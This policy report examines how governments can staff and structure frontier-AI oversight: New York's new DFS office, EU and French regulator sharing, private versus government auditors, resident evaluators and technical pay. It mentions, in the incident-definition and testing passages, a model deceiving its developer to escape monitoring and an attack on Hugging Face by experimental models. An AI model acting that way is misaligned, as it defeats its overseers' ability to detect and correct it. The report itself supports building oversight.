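Banks also buy models from outside companies. Federal bank agencies can examine the services a vendor performs for a bank, which could give them access to an AI developer. The agency that supervises credit unions lacks this power, as the Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2025. If the same model gave the same bad answer to a bank customer and a credit union customer, only the bank's regulator could examine the vendor.

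### New York's frontier AI office

New York gave a financial regulator AI oversight work that extends well beyond finance. The original RAISE Act sent incident reports to the state's homeland security division. The amended version, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), moved the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the first version imposed duties "without adequate specificity", which explains why the act was amended better than why DFS was chosen.

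The work belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DFS's acting superintendent described DIGIT to legislators as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). Under the Act, however, the office reports to the superintendent, so its independence depends on how much the superintendent interferes.

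From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The office has no stated power to refuse a developer permission, as a licensing agency could. Its fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is little for developers that all have yearly revenue above $500 million. The attorney general has to sue to impose the larger penalties.

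Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule, large developers must send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because outside testers seldom learn anything about such models. The office can also write rules requiring further reports, including information about what happened after an incident.

But the Act does not mention a power to inspect a developer or test a model. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, yet the Act does not say that the office can demand it. Legislators also dropped an early proposal to make developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office could try to fill these gaps by issuing rules, but a developer would probably argue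 that its power to require reports does not include a power to run tests.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not meet any of these criteria, so the office might first learn of it from a quarterly summary or the press.

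### Who New York has hired

DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul announced his appointment as deputy director on September 21, just over three months before the law takes effect.

In August, the New York State Department of Financial Services advertised for an assistant director for policy at $127,507 to $160,911 a year. The posting, *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), lists reviewing developers' filings and managing "AI experts and policy staff" among the duties, so the state plans to employ some specialists, though the posting gives no number. The department does not sponsor work visas, which rules out many AI researchers,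 and whoever takes the job can lose it at any time without cause.

Two other New York bodies will share the work. On November 17, 45 days before the RAISE Act takes effect, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the unit will pursue violations of the act and help investigators elsewhere in her office, and it was still hiring.

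A week earlier, Hochul had launched a research center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. The center will conduct "independent" testing of frontier systems and train safety experts, Spangler reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). It has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and will bring together more than 80 researchers, Telecompaper reported in *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*.

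New York has therefore split the reports, the lawsuits and most of the testing among three organizations. The office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general and may send them to other government bodies, but the Act doesn't say whether a university research center counts as a government body. If it doesn't count, the people best able to investigate a worrying report may never read it. A written agreement among the three organizations would settle this more cheaply than hiring a second set of engineers at DFS.

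### What a financial regulator brings to the job

DFS knows how to supervise companies that are reluctant to share information. It examines them regularly, protects what they disclose and follows up on problems. It has also built a team for an unfamiliar technology. Asrow told legislators that under her leadership the department tripled its virtual currency staff and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. Although this is her own account, it's a better sign than a new agency could offer.

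Its existing links with other regulators may also help. Keshav Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential AI safety reports. California and Illinois will receive similar reports, and comparing reports from all three states may reveal patterns that would look like chance in one.

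Charging developers for supervision is also normal for a financial regulator. MultiState notes that California's frontier law has no such charge. Because such a charge is compulsory, a developer can't punish the office by withholding payment. But so few companies will share the bill that each will have a strong interest in keeping it small.

The department has much less experience with frontier models. Its AI guidance has covered how financial companies use AI, for example to set insurance prices. A bank examiner can check whether a loan model predicted defaults correctly because the defaults eventually appear in the bank's records. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, so an examiner has to judge indirect evidence from experiments, which takes biologists and people who have trained large models.

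The AI office will also have to compete for attention within DFS, since a superintendent facing a failing bank will understandably deal with the bank first. DFS's stated mission is protecting consumers, preserving the stability of the financial system and "driving economic growth in New York through responsible innovation". In nine pages of testimony delivered a month before Hochul signed the amended law, Asrow discussed the cost of insurance at much greater length than DIGIT, which got two sentences.

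### Where sector regulators fall short

If every regulator builds its own AI team, a government pays several times for the same basic tools. A medical regulator, a bank supervisor and an insurance department would each write software to send thousands of questions to a chatbot and score the answers. They would also compete to hire the same engineers.

General-purpose models make this worse because one model can underlie products in many industries. A bank examiner might discover that a model invents figures when a document is very long. A hospital using the same model to summarize patient records needs to know that, but US bank agencies treat examination findings as confidential, so the examiner cannot simply pass them to the FDA. Each regulator also sees only the version its industry bought, with that customer's instructions and filters, and may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in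 the shared model.

Some products have no sector regulator. In the United States, for example, no agency licenses AI companions or homework helpers. A licensing body can occasionally stretch its authority, as Pennsylvania's did against Character.AI, but that case rests on the chatbot's alleged claim to be a psychiatrist. It would have been much harder for the licensing body to act against a chatbot that gave the same advice while claiming to be a friend.

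Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they deal with every week, and the comparison of state and federal bank examiners shows that some agencies are consistently more lenient than others. The FDA's ties to industry are easier to examine. Device makers' fees pay for part of its reviews, and the agency renegotiates the fees and its performance goals with the industry every five years. The current agreement expires in September 2027. The goals concern speed more than accuracy, so a reviewer who takes an extra month over a doubtful AI product worsens a performance measure that the industry tracks.

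### National regulators under the EU AI Act

The EU has tried to keep the sector knowledge and reduce the gaps. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that already check products such as medical devices and machinery also check the AI inside them, and financial supervisors check high-risk AI that banks use to provide financial services. These authorities can demand training and test data, and source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed. If an authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

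A national hospital regulator could then investigate an AI tool without employing anyone who understands how its developer trained the model. Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the 2026 amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Netherlands began coordinating its regulators before the Act existed, partly because of a scandal in which its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The tax authority had used applicants' nationality in a system that selected claims for checking. In January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms across government. Its budget for this started at €1 million a year and was due to reach €3.6 million in 2026. The authority looks for risks that cross sectors, publishes regular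 reports on them and helps other regulators interpret the rules consistently.

In November 2024 the authority and the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate recommended extending this arrangement to the AI Act. Sector regulators would keep the products they know, the data protection authority would take most high-risk uses without an obvious supervisor, and the two bodies would coordinate the rest. The plan needs national legislation to become binding. It deals well with gaps in supervision because every product must have a regulator. It does less about the shortage of engineers, because a coordinator can alert a small regulator to a problem but may have no engineers to send.

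### Sharing the engineers themselves

France has a shared team that it can send to help regulators. A decree of August 2020 created the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), a central government office of about 20 people, mostly data scientists and engineers. A law of October 2021 strengthened PEReN's legal basis and let it collect publicly available data from online platforms for experiments. Its clients include the competition authority, the data protection authority (CNIL), the media regulator (Arcom) and the economy ministry's consumer fraud office.

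PEReN cannot impose fines. When a regulator asks for help, PEReN writes the code and analyzes the data, while the regulator supplies the legal power and decides what to do with the result. This arrangement resembles the FTC's central technology office, except that PEReN's clients are separate agencies with their own leaders and laws.

In 2025 PEReN joined CNIL, the national cybersecurity agency and a group of academic researchers in a project called PANAME, to build software that tests whether an AI model leaks personal data. PEReN took on most of the programming, and CNIL took on the legal side. In a common test, an auditor gives the model some records from its training data and some similar records it has never seen. If the model is noticeably more confident about the first group, an outsider may be able to work out whose data the developer used. A regulator that shares an engineering team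 can help build tests like these, whereas CalPrivacy asked outside researchers for them.

PEReN may also have a mission conflict. It is administratively part of the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, whose job is to help French business. The conflict matters less because PEReN's clients make the enforcement decisions, but the directorate could still withhold resources from the team if it embarrassed a favored French AI company.

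Britain chose a looser arrangement. The competition, data protection and communications regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. The Forum has a chief executive and a small central staff, but its members keep their own technologists. They have published joint work on auditing algorithms, and in April 2024 they opened a pilot service that gave companies a single informal answer to questions involving more than one regulator.

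The Forum can't order a member to lend an engineer or take up a case, and no statute sets out its duties. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving it a legal basis, but the government did not do so. The Forum helps prevent contradictory advice, but a regulator that suddenly needs someone who can examine a model's weights still has to find that person itself.

### Six small teams or one pool

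A worked example can show the benefits of pooling and who bears the drawbacks. It compares a shared pool of 15 specialists with six regulators that have four each, or 24 in all. The AI audits draw on eight skills, such as statistics, computer security and the study of a model's internals, and each specialist is expert in one.

A team of four can cover at most four of the eight skills. If a case needs two skills picked at random, the team has both only 21% of the time (6 of the 28 possible pairs). Real teams would do better by hiring for their most common needs, but then all six would probably hire a statistician and none would hire an expert on model internals. The pool can cover all eight skills and have a second person for seven of them, so a resignation rarely stops a case.

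For waiting times, assume that each regulator opens two cases a month at random intervals, that a case occupies one specialist for a month on average, and that any specialist can start it. The standard formula for a queue of this kind is:

average wait in months = C / (s − λ)

Here s is the number of specialists, λ is the number of new cases a month, and C is the chance that everyone is busy when a case arrives. For a team of four, C is 17% and the wait is 0.174 / (4 − 2), or about 2.6 days. For the pool, C is 32% and the wait is 0.319 / (15 − 12), or about 3.2 days. The pool is almost as fast with nine fewer people, because a specialist in one regulator's team can sit idle while another regulator's cases wait.

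The result changes if a scandal raises one regulator's caseload from 2 to 3.6 cases a month for a long period.

| | Six teams of four | One pool of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists employed | 24 | 15 |
| Skills available to each regulator | At most 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average wait in normal times | 2.6 days | 3.2 days |
| Average wait for the busy regulator | 59 days | 13 days |
| Average wait for the other five | 2.6 days | 13 days |
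| Who sets priorities | Each regulator | The pool's head or a joint board |

With a shared pool, the busy regulator waits more than six weeks less, but the other five wait about five times as long as they would with their own teams. They will object, and somebody has to decide whose case goes first. If the pool's head decides, a small regulator may repeatedly have to wait behind a large one with a famous defendant. If the six regulators vote, they may protect their own shares and delay work on the scandal. The figures also understate the waits under both arrangements, because a case that needs the only security expert must wait for that expert even when statisticians are free.

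The regulators could agree on a rule for sharing the pool's fifteen specialists before the first dispute. Each of the six regulators could be guaranteed one specialist's time, and the other nine specialists could go to the most urgent cases under published criteria, such as continuing physical danger or evidence that is about to disappear. Each regulator would also need at least one technically trained person on its own staff to explain its priorities to the pool's engineers. At the medical regulator, for example, that person would explain that a missed stroke matters more than a false alarm.

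## Choosing between government evaluators and private auditors

A government that cannot hire enough engineers, even for a shared pool, can have private firms do the testing. It must then decide who picks the firm for each developer, who pays it and who checks its work. If the developer hires the firm, the firm has a reason to keep the developer happy. The government could instead choose the firm and send the developer the bill. In most American proposals for frontier models, the private firms are independent verification organizations.

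### Four proposals for federal testing

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier models before it, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

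| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan | None |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Private evaluators who register but need no license |
| Who chooses the auditor | The government | No detail in Transformer's account | The developer, from a licensed list (July version) | Apparently the developer |
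| Who pays | Presumably taxpayers | No detail in Transformer's account | Presumably the developer (July version) | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Who can block a release | Commerce secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce secretary, by emergency order (July version) | The government, if it convinces a court |
| Where the regulator sits | Commerce, with new powers for CAISSI | Commerce | Office of AI Security in Commerce | Commerce keeps the register |

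In an outline published on November 19, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on December 2. Under the draft, evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The Hugging Face attack, which came from experimental models inside OpenAI, shows why testing before internal use matters. Models would also have to meet government safety standards, and CAISSI could limit how fast a developer's models improve.

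Most of this would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce secretary would get the power to halt a model almost immediately. For more than a year, the secretary would therefore have to decide whether to halt models using whatever CAISSI learned from its voluntary tests. After that, the number of evaluators would matter a great deal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out a weakness in another proposal for compulsory federal testing, which would let developers release a model if the government missed a deadline. With too few evaluators, the government could miss that deadline, and the model could be released before testing was finished. Without a deadline, though, a short-staffed team could hold up every release.

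Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Private organizations would run the tests, but the official who signs the approval would need to understand the tests well enough to know when to refuse.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill, which went to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That version would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment. That organization could see unredacted records at any time.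 If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

Under the July bill, these organizations would have judged whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but deciding how much danger to accept for a better coding assistant is a political judgment. The bill would have left that judgment to a private firm retained by the developer. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards either, so its auditors may face the same problem.

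The July version was also vague about who would supervise the auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill created the responsible under secretary in a single line of definitions, yet gave that official 180 days to write the main rules. The revision has an Office of AI Security for this work and drops the July version's ban on new state rules about audits and incident reports. But the bill has lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, who is still in talks with Trahan.

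Anthropic's draft is the most lenient toward developers. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". The government can use a register to identify auditors, but a license is more useful because the government can refuse or withdraw it.

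To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent risk of casualties or damage on the scale that New York's law calls catastrophic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called the clause overriding some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June export controls on Anthropic support this argument, since Lutnick did not need a judge's permission to impose them. The July FRONTIER bill would also have ruled out that route for catastrophic risks, because it made its emergency orders the only federal way to restrict a model on those grounds. But it let the secretary act first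 and defend the order afterward, whereas under Anthropic's draft a developer could presumably keep selling the model during the court case.

### The White House's December deadline

The White House acted without waiting for Congress. In September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

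The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 30 with a firm that has never tested a frontier model. Oddly, the auditor is also due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts work on January 2 will have no agreed standard to check the controls against. The standards that follow will be the company's own.

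The commitment to hire an auditor also leaves important terms to the contract, including which models the auditor may see, whether it may read internal incident reports, and who receives its findings. The FTC might be able to sue a company that falsely told the public its auditor had approved a model, but it would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an undemanding auditor and described the result accurately.

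### Evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six companies could argue that they have already met the deadline. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work full time at the largest banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

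OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements give outsiders access that no government tester in the United States is known to have. Someone who can read a company's internal messages could notice that engineers had switched off an alarm, which a tester with only the finished model would never learn. The arrangements also solve part of the completeness problem, since an evaluator who works in the building for months hears about training runs that nobody thought to report.

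The right to redact can still badly weaken a report. Byrne complained to the British prime minister that this had happened to one on Anthropic. A regulator could read the full report and rule on each cut, but the evaluators' contracts are with the companies. Delays deserve the same scrutiny, since a newer model may have replaced the one evaluated by the time a late report appears. A contract should cap the delay and name someone other than the company to settle disputes.

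An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator whose reputation rests on working inside Anthropic would still lose a great deal if Anthropic ended the arrangement. If METR found something alarming and the company disagreed, METR could publish its findings but could not force the company to stop.

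### What changed when factories stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay comes from audits of industrial pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat had for years required many factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

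Their experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 chosen at random switched to the new arrangement, and the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. For the 233, the economists assigned the auditor at random and a central fund paid a fixed fee. Engineers from independent institutions then repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

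Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust), while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Factories responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

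Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. This matters for licensing AI auditors, because licensing mainly screens people and firms and does little about the pressure on them once they have a client.

The 233 factories got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from each change. Cheating is also harder to spot in AI audits than in pollution audits. Gujarat had a numerical pollution limit, and a second team could repeat the reading. Most AI dangers have no agreed limit, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

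Even so, the trial suggests that the payment rule in Anthropic's draft would achieve little. Factories in Gujarat did not need to tie the fee to the result, because every auditor knew that a factory could hire somebody more agreeable the next year. The July FRONTIER bill had the same weakness. It required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors were independent of the AI industry, but those reports would not remove the cause of the problem.

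Congress could instead let the regulator assign each developer an auditor at random and pay the auditor from a levy on developers, much as New York charges developers for its new AI office. The regulator would need to check for conflicts of interest before each draw, because a firm that sells consulting to a developer should not audit it. In so small a market, random assignment would also produce some bad matches. For example, a firm that specializes in cyberattack testing might draw the developer with the strongest biology model. To avoid this, the regulator could draw a lead auditor at random and let it subcontract the specialized parts, which the July bill allowed.

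Repeat tests deter false passes more easily when the regulator assigns the auditors. Suppose an auditor expects a damning report to cost it $3.6 million in future business. The government repeats one audit in five, and a repeat exposes a false pass three times out of four, so a dishonest auditor faces a 15% chance of exposure. The penalty must then exceed $24 million ($3.6 million divided by 0.15) to make a false pass unprofitable. A small firm could not pay that much, and a regulator with only three licensed firms would hesitate to close one. If the regulator assigns the work, a damning report costs the auditor almost no future business, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter lying.

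A government could choose its auditors at random and still let experienced officials decide which AI models need the closest look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), another experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, found that extra inspections at randomly chosen factories achieved little, because the regulator's staff were already good at finding the worst polluters. It estimated that inspections the staff chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

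### What happened to resident bank examiners

The SAFE AI Act would remove developers' power to hire and pay their evaluators, but the evaluators would work inside the companies every day. American bank regulators have placed examiners inside banks for decades, with mixed results.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks. One person he interviewed recalled, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim relied on interviews, so his report cannot show how common the problem was or how much it changed decisions.

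Carmen Segarra's case made the same problem public. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs, then dismissed her after about seven months. She said her managers had pressed her to change a finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and *This American Life* later released excerpts in which colleagues sounded reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied dismissing her for her findings, and the courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds.

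Working on site did not guarantee that examiners would catch problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades run from London, even though the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld some information, but also that the examiners had not followed up on routine reports showing that the trading unit had broken its risk limits more than 300 times in a few months. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly miss a suppressed alarm in a log with thousands of entries.

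All these examiners worked for public agencies, so putting AI evaluators on a government payroll would not by itself keep them independent. They would still socialize with the developer's engineers, come to share their assumptions, and perhaps hope for a job at the company.

However, moving examiners far away seems to be worse. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied banks after a federal agency closed the field offices that supervised them. Compared with similar banks, these banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. The study is about nearby offices, not desks inside the bank, but it is better evidence than a few scandals because it covers many banks and has a comparison group.

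A sensible design would keep evaluators close to the evidence and have somebody else make the decisions. Resident evaluators could collect logs, run tests and send their raw notes to a team outside the company, which would write the findings. Bank agencies already move their lead examiners after about five years, and a 2004 law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised within a year of leaving the agency. Five years is a long time in AI, so moving evaluators after two would be better. The outside team should also keep every draft, so that if a serious finding disappears between the resident's notes and the final report, an inspector general can ask who removed it.

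### The expertise a government has to keep

A government that uses private auditors still needs its own engineers. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let about 1,500 Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf, with roughly 45 officials overseeing them. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two crashes, which killed 346 people, and that the FAA had failed to oversee the company properly. Auditors at independent verification organizations would not work for the developer, but officials who cannot follow the technical work could miss a bad audit just as easily.

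Accounting offers a better model. Since the Enron scandal, a public board has inspected the firms that audit American companies by reviewing a selection of their audits. It found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These deficiencies mean that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions, not that the companies' accounts were wrong, and the board deliberately picks many risky audits. Even so, these firms have detailed standards and decades of practice, so a regulator should expect new AI auditors to do worse at first.

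The 72-hour referral shows what government staff would have to do. Suppose a verification organization tells the Commerce secretary on a Friday that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Staff have to get access to the model that day, rerun the most important tests and decide whether the answers would work, which takes both a biologist and a machine-learning engineer. A statistician has to check whether the result could be a fluke. Someone who understands how the company serves its models then has to work out whether it can block the dangerous answers without shutting down the whole product. If the developer contests the order, one of these people will have to defend it at the hearing.

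Supervision also requires work before any emergency. Government scientists have to write the standards, because an auditor who defines failure can define it leniently. They should own the test questions and scripts so that the knowledge does not leave with a contractor, a risk the EU's AI Office also faces. They could also test auditors by including planted cases like Houston's in the licensing exam.

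With so few frontier developers, using private auditors may reduce the government's staffing needs less than it hopes. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and each model takes four specialists six weeks to test. Testing them all would take 576 weeks of work, or about 13 full-time people if each works 46 weeks a year. If private auditors ran the tests and the government repeated one audit in five, the repeats would take fewer than three people. But if the tests call for eight different skills, the government would still need at least eight specialists to judge the auditors' work, about five fewer than it would need to do all the testing itself. This supports the Institute for Security and Technology's argument that, with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

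Placing evaluators inside the companies costs more. To put six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, matching METR's six at Anthropic, the government would need 36 evaluators. At the roughly $250,000 per position that California estimated for its AI program, they would cost $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISSI's current budget. An earlier draft bill in Congress would have authorized much more, $100 million a year, for the center to run a system of private auditors, according to LawAI.

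Private auditors make more sense as the number of companies grows. If a state wanted yearly checks on 3,000 employers that use AI to screen job applicants, and each check took one specialist two weeks, it would need about 130 auditors. Few states would hire that many, but a team of eight could write the standard, assign the private audit firms and repeat about 180 of the audits each year.

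## Recruiting, paying and keeping technical staff

A specialist who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more at an AI company than in government. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) reports that technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. No government will match that, so public bodies compete mainly with one another for the minority of specialists who would accept lower pay.

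### Budgets, headcount and pay

The table converts pounds at $1.35, the rate Transformer used.

| Organization | Yearly budget | Technical staff | Top of usual pay range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million appropriated, plus about $5 million from a loan (fiscal 2026) | No public figure; total staff under a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026) | $195,200 on the main federal scale (2025) |
| UK AISI | £66 million, or $89 million (undated) | More than 100 (2026) | £145,000, or $196,000 (September 2026) |
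| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, or $55 million (2025) | Most of the 40-odd people in its safety unit (2026) | $120,000 (autumn 2025) |
| New York's frontier AI office | Charged to developers from January 2027 | No public figure; its first full-time employee, a lawyer, started in fall 2026 | $160,911, for a policy post (August 2026) |
| Leading AI companies | Billions of dollars (2026) | Hundreds or thousands each (2026) | $1 million or more (autumn 2025) |

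The British budget comes from the AI Security Institute's *About* page, and the British pay comes from its job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. The American pay figure is the top salary in the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington, which IFP, a think tank, used to estimate what CAISI's technical staff cost. The British and American maximum salaries are within $1,000 of each other, so pay alone can't explain why Britain has built a much larger team.

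The EU AI Office pays less, although its staff owe little tax. It had more than 140 employees in 2026, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the AI Act employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. If the Commission fills every post, those units will have just over half the minimum of 200 staff that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued they needed.

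Published comparisons of the British and American budgets seem to conflict because they count CAISSI's funding differently. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISSI's funding, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November put the ratio at about eight to one. The Associated Press counted only CAISSI's $10 million appropriation. Transformer counted $15 million, adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP says the center received that loan across fiscal 2025 and 2026.

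Dividing $89 million by $15 million gives 5.9, and dividing it by $10 million gives 8.9, not eight, so the Associated Press may have used a different British figure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 spending plan gave the institute £240 million. Over four years, that would be £60 million a year, or about $81 million, which is roughly eight times $10 million.

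The larger ratio better reflects CAISSI's current position because the loan's second fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026. The president asked Congress for $27 million for the following year. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST, the center's parent, $55 million for AI research and measurement, so CAISSI's share was less than a fifth.

### Ways around the ordinary hiring rules

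Britain pays technical staff a normal civil service salary plus a technical allowance. At the top level the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the £145,000 total. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base to the employee's pension. The allowance lets one institute pay engineers more without raising everyone else's salary, but a future minister could cut it more easily than the base.

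In the United States, NIST has its own performance-based pay system and, according to IFP, can pay senior researchers above the ordinary federal maximum through special scientific posts. It can also hire quickly for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. A vacancy notice from CAISI, as the center was then called, used direct-hire authority, which lets officials hire without ranking applicants or applying the usual preference for military veterans. A Senate bill would extend NIST's separate authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to the unofficial summary on congress.wiki, but it had not advanced since its introduction in February 2026.

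Fixed terms help a host recruit people who don't want a government career. CAISI's notice offered an appointment that could be extended to four years. It also warned of a possible one-year trial, after which the job ends unless an official certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". That condition is worrying for a tester, who might report an embarrassing result shortly before needing the certification. New staff had reason to worry, since Axios reported in February 2025 that NIST's probationary employees, including some at the institute, expected to lose their jobs.

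A host can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, and other agencies can lend CAISSI their employees without charge. Fellowships bring in younger researchers. One CAISSI team takes fellows twice a year through a National Academies program, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Fellows cost little and know recent methods, but many will leave before a case reaches trial.

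These tools help only if there are open posts. In March, Smith (2026) reported in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the center was inviting AI experts to apply. By September 30, all six of its teams had stopped hiring.

### The US Tech Force

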